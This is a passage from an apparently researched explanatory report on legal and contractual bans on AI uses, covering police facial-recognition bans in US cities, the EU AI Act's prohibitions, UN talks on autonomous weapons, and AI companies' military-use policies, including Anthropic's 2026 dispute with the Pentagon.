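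Among the city bans, San Francisco's is the most likely to have held. It was still in the city's Administrative Code in November 2025, although Proposition E, a 2024 ballot measure, had loosened the rules on other police surveillance, for example by letting officers try a new tool for a year before submitting a policy on it to the Board of Supervisors. Of the surveillance reports through 2024 that the police department lists on its website, only the one from early 2023 discloses facial recognition requests.

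The ban's wording probably helped it hold. Because the supervisors had banned information from facial recognition as well as the software, the department treated outside searches as violations rather than defending them. It also had to report them, which made it harder for the practice to become routine. But outsiders can't distinguish a department that hides its searches from one that makes none, so the evidence that the ban has held is weak, especially given Boudin's claim about the fliers.

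### What the police gain and what can go wrong

Police ask for exceptions because they think facial recognition solves serious crimes that would otherwise go unsolved. When New Orleans police campaigned for repeal, the city had had 67 percent more homicide reports in two years than in the two years before. After ten inmates escaped from the city's jail in May 2025, Kirkpatrick said the technology had identified one of them the same day. Project NOLA claims that its cameras helped with at least 34 arrests. Some of Austin's searches also seem to have found the right person. One search linked a man to an armed robbery, and prosecutors said he had the same hand tattoo as the robber on video, though he maintains that he is innocent.

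These are individual cases, and nobody has shown how many crimes would have gone unsolved without the technology. Before the 2022 vote, WWL-TV reported, Councilmember Lesli Harris told New Orleans police that they had "no data" showing that it worked. The approved procedure has since provided little evidence that it does, because city records link it to only one arrest between October 2022 and the Post's investigation in May 2025. Kirkpatrick also cited the attack that killed 14 people on Bourbon Street on New Year's Day 2025. The independent review of that attack recommended that the city consider several new police tools, but facial recognition was not among them.

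Opponents of police facial recognition point to wrongful arrests. By May 2024, at least seven innocent Americans had sued over arrests involving the technology, and six of them were Black. A year later, the Post's count had risen to at least eight. A 2019 federal study found that the software made more mistakes with people of colour, and police have sometimes arrested people based on a match without independent evidence. Eight is surely an undercount, since defendants often never learn that facial recognition was used to identify them, though it is a small number for a technology that police use across the country.

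Neither side can say how often the searches help or harm. There is better evidence for the argument that oversight is weak. Police in Austin and New Orleans used the technology outside the rules for many months without their city councils knowing.

### Who could detect a breach, and what happened next

The wording of the bans failed mainly where police received help they had not formally requested. An exception for accidental receipt makes sense, because a department can't control what people send it. It becomes a loophole when the same outsider keeps sending matches and officers come to expect them. New Orleans closed much of this loophole in 2020, because its exception did not cover searches made with the city's knowledge.

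The explicit requests in San Francisco and Austin were failures of enforcement. Both cities had tried to ban such searches, but outsiders had little chance of noticing them. Officers made their requests by email and rarely mentioned facial recognition in police reports. Prosecutors in most places don't have to tell defendants about a match, because the authorities treat it as a lead rather than evidence. San Francisco's supervisors received the department's account in February 2023, nearly three years after the first request. The Austin searches came to light through documents that the Post obtained from records requests and anonymous sources.

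San Francisco originally let anyone sue over a violation after giving the city 30 days to correct it. The December 2019 amendment allowed only people "affected" by the violation to sue, and only if the department had not corrected it within the 30 days. A person whose face the police secretly searched for is unlikely to know they can sue. It's also unclear how a department could correct a search it has already made, although it could promise better training and argue that this was enough. A successful plaintiff can get a court order and legal fees, but the ordinance sets no fine. The supervisors appear to have dropped a draft clause that made some knowing violations a misdemeanor. Even that clause covered only "City owned" technology, so it would not have applied to an officer who asked Daly City for a search.

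The police department told the San Francisco Board of Supervisors that internal or independent investigators had examined the requests, but Sernoffsky would not tell the Post whether the department had disciplined anyone. In April 2023 the supervisors voted 9 to 0 to accept that year's surveillance reports from city departments. Their resolution, *Annual Surveillance Report Regarding Surveillance Technology* (2023), noted the four requests and the department's promise of better training, and imposed no penalty.

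## The European Union's bans on biometric identification and other AI practices

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a much narrower practice than San Francisco's ban on facial recognition, but it binds the police of nearly every member state rather than the departments of one city. An officer therefore usually cannot avoid the ban by asking a neighbouring force for help. Article 5 lists the AI practices the Act prohibits. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(h) has forbidden the police to use live remote biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions. Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by matching their faces or other bodily features against a database. According to the Act's recitals, this ban does not bind Denmark, and Ireland has a partial opt-out.

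### Six conditions

The ban applies only if six conditions are all met. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), contains the legal definitions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) explains them with examples. The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*.

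| Condition | What it covers | What falls outside |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Running the system | Making, selling or installing it |
| Biometric identification | Comparing a face, voice, gait or similar feature with a database to find out who someone is | Verification, such as an airport gate that compares a traveller's face with the photo in their passport |
| Remote | People who take no active part, even if signs tell them about the cameras | People who step up to a scanner to enter a building |
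| Real-time | Matching without significant delay | Matching recorded footage later |
| Publicly accessible space | Physical places open to an indefinite number of people, including those that charge for entry | Websites, homes, prisons, border checkpoints, workplaces with controlled entry |
| Law-enforcement purpose | Police work, by the police or on their behalf | A hotel that looks out for VIP guests, or a shop that looks for thieves on its own account |

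A system that fails any one of these conditions falls outside the ban, which is why the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls the ban "narrowly tailored". Such a system is not necessarily legal. Most fall into the Act's "high-risk" category, which carries its own duties, and data protection law still applies. For example, the Dutch regulator would not let a supermarket scan customers' faces to catch shoplifters, and a French court rejected a face-scanning trial in two schools because badges would have been enough.

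The ban covers only the use of a system, so a city can build all of it in advance. The Commission gives the hypothetical example of police who install cameras capable of live facial recognition near places of worship, doctors' offices and bars popular with LGBT people. Installing the cameras would not break the ban, but using them to identify everyone who passes would.

The ban in point (h) applies only to biometric identification, which gives developers a reason to design systems that avoid it. The Commission thinks the ban can cover software that follows a suspect from camera to camera. But its guidance on a neighbouring ban, on sorting people into sensitive categories by their biometric data, excludes sorting by clothes or accessories. By the same reasoning, software that tracked a person through a city by their red jacket would probably fall outside point (h), even though it might be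 almost as useful to the police over a single afternoon.

The police could also get help from a private body. According to the Commission, such a body acts on behalf of the police if they delegate a task to it or ask for its support in a specific case, and they must also instruct and supervise it on all major aspects. The ban therefore covers a shopping centre that looks for shoplifters for the police, but not one that does so for itself. An arrangement like the one in New Orleans, where a private camera network sent matches to officers, is harder to classify. A court might decide that the police had in effect asked for the matches, but the requirement of instruction and supervision would give the police a good argument that the network was not acting on their behalf.

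### The exceptions and their safeguards

A member state may let its police use live identification for three objectives:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying someone suspected of a listed offence that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

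The list, in Annex II of the Act, has 16 entries, including terrorism, murder, rape, kidnapping, drug trafficking, armed robbery, sabotage and environmental crime, but not burglary, fraud or ordinary theft. The Future of Privacy Forum expects practice to differ between countries because sentences do. A parliament could make an offence eligible by raising its maximum sentence to the threshold, but only if the offence is already on the list.

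The search must also have a target. In one of the Commission's examples, police park a van with live facial recognition outside a football stadium and compare the crowd with a watch list of suspects, people of interest to the intelligence services and vulnerable people. This is illegal even if some of the suspects committed listed crimes, because the police have no information that any of them will be at the match. If the police had a photograph of a wanted drug trafficker and reason to expect him at a festival, they could look for him there.

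The Act allows live identification only "to confirm the identity of the specifically targeted individual". The Commission reads this rather loosely in terrorism cases. If police know that a group plans an attack but not who will carry it out, they may search for the faces of all its known members. This is sensible in an emergency, but it turns a search for one person into a search for a group, and the police decide who belongs to it.

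Before deploying a system, the police must assess its effects on fundamental rights and register it in a non-public section of an EU database. A judge or an independent authority must then approve each use and limit its duration, its area and the people sought. In an urgent case the police may start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and delete all the data and results. They must also report every use to two regulators. They may not arrest someone, or take any other decision with adverse legal effects for that person, solely because of a match.

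The ban is complete in each country unless that country passes a law adopting one or more of the exceptions. National parliaments may permit less than the Act does but not more, and they must send their laws to the Commission within 30 days. The exceptions are harder to widen than most because a parliament must first write the wider version into a public statute. Police cannot widen them by habit, as American soldiers did with tear gas in Vietnam.

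The Act also has an exclusion outside Article 5 with none of these safeguards. It covers AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever operates them. The word "exclusively" narrows this exclusion, whereas "sole object" in the 1899 Hague Declaration narrowed the ban itself. A camera network shared by the police and an intelligence service therefore remains under the Act when the police use it. But the intelligence service could run a live search through the same cameras for national security purposes without a judge's approval or a restriction to listed offences, unless national law required them. Governments have a strong incentive to say that a search is for national security, and outsiders will rarely know enough to dispute this.

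### One camera network, live and delayed

Suppose a city's police are looking for a burglar. If they use software to compare the burglar's photograph in real time with every face that passes cameras in the city's streets and metro stations, they break the ban, because burglary is not a listed offence.

If the network instead stores its footage and the police run the same comparison the next morning, the ban no longer applies, even though the cameras, software and suspect are the same. The Act calls this "post" remote biometric identification and treats it as high-risk.

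The drafters foresaw that police might add a pause to escape the ban on "real-time" biometric identification, so the definition of "real-time" includes "limited short delays in order to avoid circumvention". It gives no number of minutes, which at least prevents police from choosing a delay just over a fixed limit. The Commission says a delay is generally significant at least when the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them.

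Under this test, whether matching counts as live depends on the place. Matching faces after twenty minutes would still be live at a two-hour concert, but the same delay might count as significant in a station hall that commuters cross in two minutes. In a city full of cameras, police who matched all the footage every twenty minutes could follow someone's movements fairly closely while arguing that each match came after the person had gone. That argument would fail under the Commission's other description of real-time systems, as those that let the user track people and react quickly. The Commission leaves the question to case-by-case assessment, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding answer.

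In another of the Commission's examples, a protester organises a march without notifying the city, an offence that carries up to six months in prison. The police compare footage from street and metro cameras with photographs on social media. Doing this live would be illegal because the offence is not on the list and its maximum sentence is far below four years, but the AI Act does not prohibit doing it afterwards. The Commission doubts in a footnote that such a search would be strictly necessary, as EU law on police data requires. The example comes from *Glukhin v Russia*, a 2023 case in which the European Court of Human Rights found that using facial recognition against a peaceful protester, live or afterwards, was disproportionate.

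Article 26(10) of the Act does limit delayed searches. The police need approval from a judicial or administrative authority within 48 hours, except when they first identify a potential suspect, and every search must be linked to an offence, a threat or a missing person. But the 2026 amendment postponed these and the other duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. For now, live matching is almost entirely banned, while delayed matching is subject only to data protection and national law.

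### From the 2021 proposal to the final text

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 already had this structure. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), an academic chapter on Article 5, says that the proposal banned certain kinds of manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring and live identification by police, and that lawmakers later added further bans. The exception for suspects was wider in the proposal than in the final law, covering the 32 kinds of offence in the EU's law on arrest warrants if they carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. The EU's data protection authorities responded to the proposal by calling for a general ban on automated recognition of people in public.

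On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament voted by 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, for a text that banned live biometric identification in public places without exceptions. The ban was not limited to law enforcement, so it would have applied to shops and stadiums too. The text also banned delayed identification unless a judge approved it in connection with a serious crime.

National governments wanted the police exceptions back. Investigate Europe, a group of journalists who obtained records of closed meetings between governments, reported in January 2025 that France had led the effort to loosen the rules, including with an exclusion for national security. The Commission's proposal had excluded only military systems. In the December 2023 compromise, Parliament gave up the full ban, and governments accepted the shorter list of offences, the four-year threshold and additional safeguards.

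The argument against a full ban is that police may need biometric identification in emergencies. If someone abducts a child and drives off, the police may have a good photograph and only a few hours, and they could use cameras along the likely route to find the child. The Commission also gives the example of a man who runs through a park with a knife, looking for victims. A ban without exceptions would forbid these searches even with a judge's approval, and a single well-publicised death could end the whole ban, as rising murder figures did in New Orleans. Defenders of delayed matching add that detectives have always gone through recordings after a crime, and that software only makes this faster.

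Critics answer that police cannot search for one child without scanning everyone who walks past, and that a network built to investigate kidnappings will still be available when a government wants to use it for something else. They also doubt that delaying identification makes much difference to protesters, because someone who expects the police to identify them next week has nearly as much reason to stay at home as someone who expects it today.

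The critics seem right about the deterrent effect on protest, and the Commission itself lists the feeling of constant surveillance among the reasons for the ban. But live matching adds a separate danger, because officers can stop a person within minutes and have little time to notice a software mistake. The compromise deals with that danger much better than with the deterrent effect.

### Hungary's law against banned assemblies

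Hungary tested the ban within weeks. In March 2025 its parliament amended three laws in 24 hours, without public debate, according to a legal analysis by the digital rights network EDRi. The amendments, which took effect on 15 April, banned assemblies that break a prohibition on "depicting or promoting homosexuality", which in effect meant Budapest Pride. They also made attending a banned assembly an infraction, a minor offence punishable by a fine, and allowed the police to use facial recognition for any infraction, including jaywalking.

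If police matched faces live, Hungary's law plainly violated the AI Act. Attending a march is not one of the offences the Act lists, and it carried a fine rather than the four-year prison term the Act requires for identifying suspects live. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped write the Act, said that Hungary's law appeared to allow live surveillance at Pride, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*. He called Hungary "the first big test" for the Act in an interview with Euronews (2025). But a Commission spokesperson told Euronews that the law's legality would depend on whether police matched faces live or afterwards.

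This was hard to settle because of how Hungary's system works. The police send images to the Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences, a separate body, which compares them with its register. The government could present this as ordinary work on recorded images. Four civil society groups argued in ECNL's *Hungary’s new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act* (2025) that the new rules broke the Act, and EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* describes the technology as "near real-time". If an officer could send a picture and get a name during the march, the Commission's own test would support their view, because the marcher would still be there.

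Hungary might also have argued that fining people for infractions was not law enforcement, since the Act defines that term using the phrase "criminal offences". Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged* describes a letter in which three of the groups anticipated this argument. They asked the Commission to begin infringement proceedings and insisted that calling attendance an infraction did not exempt Hungary from EU law. The argument would probably have failed, because the Act's definition also includes preventing threats to public security, and the Commission gives police measures at demonstrations as an example.

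Budapest Pride went ahead on 28 June 2025 with a huge crowd, and the police later said that they would not penalise the people who took part. This removed the most obvious route to a court ruling on whether Hungary's system was live, and no court is known to have decided the question. The Act's penalties also did not apply until 2 August, five weeks after the march, although people could already rely on the ban in national courts. Each member state still decides how far it can fine its own police. AlgorithmWatch's *Biometric anti-queer hostility in Hungary* (2025) launched a petition that, in contrast to the Commission's careful distinction, demanded a complete ban on face recognition in public spaces.

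Hungarian voters changed the situation before any court did. Viktor Orbán lost power in the April 2026 elections, and on 13 October the new parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the rules on portraying and promoting sexual diversity from his child protection law, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026). That should remove the main ground for banning Pride. But a separate statute grants the power to use facial recognition for infractions, and that power does not depend on the deleted wording. *Kurswechsel in Ungarn* (Bayer, 2026) reported that human rights advocates praised the vote but still saw decisive gaps.

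### Emotion recognition at work and in schools

Point (f) of the same article bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Unlike the ban on live identification, which covers only use, this ban also prohibits companies from marketing such systems for offices or classrooms.

The Commission limits the ban on emotion recognition to systems that rely on biometric data, which include facial expressions, voice and typing rhythm, but not the content of written text. It also separates emotions from physical states, so software that detects a tired driver is legal. Software that counts how often a newsreader smiles is also legal, but concluding from the smiles that the newsreader is happy would be emotion recognition. The Commission explicitly says that a vendor cannot avoid the ban by claiming to measure an employee's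 "attitude" instead.

The Commission reads the exception for "medical or safety reasons" narrowly. A broad reading could have created a large exception, since almost any employer can say it worries about stress. The medical exception covers approved medical devices used for therapy, and the safety exception covers protecting life and health but not preventing theft. An employer may not monitor staff for burnout or depression. It may monitor stress or poor concentration where these create a specific danger, for example around hazardous machinery, but may not use the data to judge performance.

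The Commission allows a call centre to analyse its employees' emotions for personal training, provided that the results do not reach the personnel department or affect anyone's job. The Act contains no exception for training. The Commission justifies the ban by pointing to the imbalance of power between employers and workers, and training that cannot affect a career arguably avoids that problem. But an employee has no easy way to check where the results go. The call centre may also analyse its customers' voices for anger, because customers are not at work. A recording of a call contains both voices, so whether the software is legal depends on whose voice it analyses and how the company uses the results.

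### The ban on "nudification" systems

The newest bans in Article 5 began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced that month in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. They cover AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, often called nudification apps, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the Act did not include these bans. National governments and the European Parliament each added a version in 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

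Point (ba) at first seems to define the ban only by a system's effects. It covers any system that "generates or manipulates" realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. Nearly any capable image generator could do this, so a new paragraph, 1a, narrows the ban and defines it differently for different people.

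The ban applies to companies that put a system on the market if either of two tests is met. The first is whether the system's intended purpose is to produce such material. The Act determines intended purpose from the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. An app that advertises undressing people would be banned under this test, but a company could try to avoid it by calling its app a photo editor and not mentioning nudity.

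The second alternative, which deals with that company, applies if the system's design, training or capabilities make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Under this effect test, the provider's description of the product no longer matters, but a general image generator remains legal if its safeguards work. Recital 12 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, mentions cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, and filtering its output. The safeguards must match the state of the art and account for foreseeable attempts to bypass them, and the provider must respond when people report misuse.

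Under paragraph 1a, people who use a system break the ban only if they use it for the purpose of producing the forbidden material. Producing a forbidden image by accident does not break the ban, and neither does lawful use of a badly protected system.

This combination prevents companies from relying on their own account of what a system is for, as producers of landmines and lasers could. It also makes the line less bright. "Reasonable and adequate" is a standard, like the "feasible precautions" in the laser protocol, and regulators will have to decide how many failures a safeguard may have. A list of required filters would have been easier to check but would soon have been out of date. The recital also states that the ban, which prohibits releasing a system without protection, should not stop companies from developing the underlying capability.

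The ban still has several limits that someone could exploit. It covers only realistic depictions of an identifiable person, which excludes cartoons. It also excludes partly nude pictures that show no intimate parts, so an app may still put a stranger into a bikini without her consent. Editing an existing intimate picture is covered only if the edit increases the exposure or changes the sexual activity. Releasing a system as open source does not avoid the ban, because the Act's exemption for open-source software does not extend to Article 5.

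The largest gap is that the ban on use does not cover individuals acting privately, because the Act's definition of a "deployer" (the person or body using a system) excludes personal, non-professional activity. A teenager who uses an app at home to turn a classmate's photograph into a nude image is therefore outside the ban on use, though criminal law may apply. The ban will protect the classmate mainly by keeping such apps off the market, which depends on whether regulators can reach providers outside the EU.

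## Military AI: autonomous weapons and the terms of company contracts

The EU's AI Act excludes purely military AI, and no treaty bans autonomous weapons, although governments have discussed such a treaty in Geneva for more than a decade. The companies that sell military AI have set some of the most specific limits on it in their usage policies and contracts.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

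The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This widely used definition is an effect test, but the directive regulates such weapons and does not ban them. Senior officials must review most of them before development and again before fielding, and their design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

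The directive defines a weapon as semi-autonomous if it "is intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. Homing missiles that lock on to a target only after launch still count as semi-autonomous if crews fire them in a way that makes the selected target likely to be the only one in the missile's view. Whether a missile needs the senior review can therefore depend on the crew's instructions as well as the hardware.

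The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) uses a similar definition, covering weapons that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". The ICRC wants to ban only those that have unpredictable effects or target people. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes that the ban on targeting people cover systems "designed or used" so that a person's "presence, proximity or contact" triggers them. The landmine treaties contain almost the same phrase but refer only to design, which let Finland keep charges that a soldier could convert into mines with a tripwire. The words "or used" would cover a drone built to hunt tanks if soldiers set it to hunt people.

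The ICRC doubts that armies could use autonomous weapons against people without a serious risk of hitting civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects the weapons to spread to police forces and criminals. It would restrict other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A bus carrying soldiers can also be a lawful target, but the soldiers may have left by the time the weapon strikes.

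China submitted a narrower proposal to the UN talks in 2022. It divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and gave the unacceptable ones five basic characteristics:

- lethality: the weapon carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill
- autonomy: no human intervenes or has control during the entire task
- impossibility of termination: nobody can stop the weapon once it has started
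- indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets
- evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect

### One munition under four definitions

The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a cross between a drone and a missile. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), by the law professor Aurel Sari, explains how it works. A crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, searches for radar signals and compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars. When it finds a match, it dives on the radar, but it aborts if the radar stops transmitting. People decide in advance which types of radar are legitimate targets and how close a match must be, but nobody chooses the individual radar it hits.

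| Wording | Does the Harpy fit the definition? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| US directive | Yes | Senior review, but no ban |
| UN experts' text of 2026 | Yes, unless the crew has chosen the specific radar | It must comply with the law of war |
| ICRC proposal | Yes, but it targets radars and not people | Probably no ban, but limits on targets, area and duration |
| China's 2022 paper | It is not "unacceptable" | No ban |

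The Harpy lacks at least two of China's five characteristics. It attacks only signals that match its library, so it does not kill regardless of target, and it does not learn new abilities in flight. If a ban applies only to weapons with all five characteristics, as the paper seems to mean, it would probably cover nothing in use today. It would also restrict armies little in future, because commanders have no use for an indiscriminate weapon that they can't stop. The law of war already forbids indiscriminate weapons. A defender of the list could answer that it would rule out the most frightening machines before anyone builds them, and that military powers might sign it.

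A broad definition doesn't guarantee a broad ban. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, defined autonomous weapons broadly enough to include the Harpy. But its main prohibition covered only weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or are "otherwise incapable of being used in compliance with [international humanitarian law]". Using such weapons is already illegal. The ICRC asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people partly so that the text would not "merely restate" existing law.

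### How the UN experts settled on a definition

The experts met under the same 1980 convention as the negotiators of the laser protocol. On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, they agreed on a text that defines an autonomous weapon by its ability to identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Several governments tried to change this definition in the final week.

Some wanted the definition to depend on what a system was designed to do or on its primary function. Ireland objected that adding "designed to" would create a loophole. Before the group adopted the definition, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record that the group had considered and rejected these proposals. "What matters is what a system is capable of doing," he said, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. This avoided the arguments about designers'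 intentions that have troubled the laser and landmine treaties.

According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the United States, with South Korea's support, asked to limit the definition to systems that engage a target "with lethal force". Panama opposed such a limit because the law of war protects civilians from injury as well as death, and protects their property from attack. The limit could also have helped a government argue that a weapon like the Harpy, which attacks equipment, was outside the definition. South Africa proposed the words "positively identify" to make the systems more reliable. Read literally, that change could exclude a weapon that often misidentifies its targets, even though such a weapon needs rules more than most.

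The group kept one important exclusion, meant for ordinary guided missiles. A system is outside the definition when the people planning or carrying out an attack determine "the specific target or specific group of targets". According to another United Nations transcript, Ireland called this a loophole because the operator's knowledge becomes more outdated the longer a weapon stays in the air. For example, civilian lorries might join a military convoy an hour after the operator picked it out. Bangladesh preferred "group of specific targets", so that a human would have to choose every target in the group.

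The chair tried to limit the exclusion by stating that the group of targets must be one that people have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. Under his interpretation, if they choose only a category, such as air-defence radars, and the system finds the individual radars, it is still an autonomous weapon. This is sensible, but it is in his statement and not in the definition, so a government could dispute it later. The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with his principle that only capability matters, because the same Harpy seems to be an autonomous weapon when its crew sends it to search an area, but not when they send it after one known radar.

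### The decision of 21 November 2026

The experts' text is not binding. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and the deletion of important paragraphs, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Turkey accepted the text on the understanding that it created no new legal obligations.

The convention's 128 parties then met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with it. Because they decide by consensus, any one of them could block a treaty. On 21 November they agreed to spend 2027 and 2028 on the "elaboration" of an international instrument on autonomous weapons. The conference president, Julien Thöni, said that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The parties will draft the instrument before they decide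 whether it will be binding.

JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States wanted voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law was enough, and had said in September that each state should choose its own form of human control. China supported further work on rules, by consensus. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate binding rules, while Switzerland called the outcome a "significant step forward".

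The argument for consensus is that rules on autonomous weapons will achieve little if the countries that build them stay out. Ukraine similarly told the expert group that an instrument's effectiveness would depend on states' readiness to accept it. But consensus also lets the countries with the most to lose from a ban weaken both its wording and its legal force.

### OpenAI and Google drop their military bans

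Companies can adopt and remove bans much faster than governments can. Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare" uses. The Intercept reported that month that the company had removed the ban on military use. The new policy prohibited users from harming themselves or others and kept a ban on using OpenAI's services to "develop or use weapons".

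OpenAI said it wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. It added that some national security work fitted its mission, such as a cybersecurity project with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and that the old wording left it unclear whether such work was allowed. This is a fair criticism of the old ban, which covered an army's payroll as well as its missiles. In December 2024, under the narrower rule, OpenAI announced a partnership with the arms maker Anduril on defences against drones, which it presented as protecting American troops. Equipment that destroys an attacking drone is a weapon in the ordinary sense, so the policy now depended on a distinction, which its text did not spell out, between defending people and harming them.

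In 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google pledged not to pursue weapons or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, or surveillance that violated international norms. The word "principal" left some room for technology with several uses. In February 2025 Google published new AI principles without any list of forbidden applications. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI, and that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security.

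OpenAI and Google could rewrite their bans just by changing a web page, so they didn't need to reinterpret them. Leaving the landmine treaty, by contrast, took Finland months.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic kept two of its limits on military use and ended up in court. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's policy for the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While these limits were in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

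In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing the department and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but not the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

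At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. The formal supply-chain risk designation followed on 3 March.

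Hegseth had used two statutes, so the dispute went to two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). On 8 April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation made under the other statute. MeriTalk reported that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

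The final rulings also conflicted. On 27 August Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. She found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to Claude once it was running in a national security system, and noted that the government was still discussing working with the company on its newer model, Mythos. On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It found that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the supply-chain statute or the Constitution (quoted in Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

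On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it, because since 2018 that court has reversed several panel rulings that favoured the executive.

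### Who should draw the line

The government's main argument is that military decisions belong to elected leaders and their appointees. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable but said that no vendor would have a veto over his department. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds the practical objection that commanders face uncertainty if the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful uses. This uncertainty matters during an operation, when a commander can't stop to argue about what a contract means.

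Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular operation. Anthropic argued that it knew how its models failed, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address". It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

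Both sides are partly right. A government has a much better claim than a company to make rules for its army, and voters can't remove a chief executive. But a company that won't sell its product for two purposes has no veto if the customer can buy elsewhere, and Hegseth said he had many other vendors. Neither court had to decide whether the two limits were wise. Lin said the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier, and the dispute before her was about how far it could punish a supplier that refused.

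The limits were also weaker than the dispute over them suggests. The California court described them as purely contractual, because Anthropic could not enforce them technologically and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. The company would have had as much trouble discovering a breach as San Francisco's supervisors had discovering breaches by the city's police.

### "Lawful" and "intentionally" in OpenAI's agreement

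OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. The company said its technology would not direct autonomous weapons, carry out mass domestic surveillance or make high-stakes automated decisions, and it then published parts of the contract. On 2 March, after criticism, it announced stronger wording on surveillance, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had rushed the original announcement.

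| | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's agreement, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Permitted uses, with restrictions | "All lawful purposes" |
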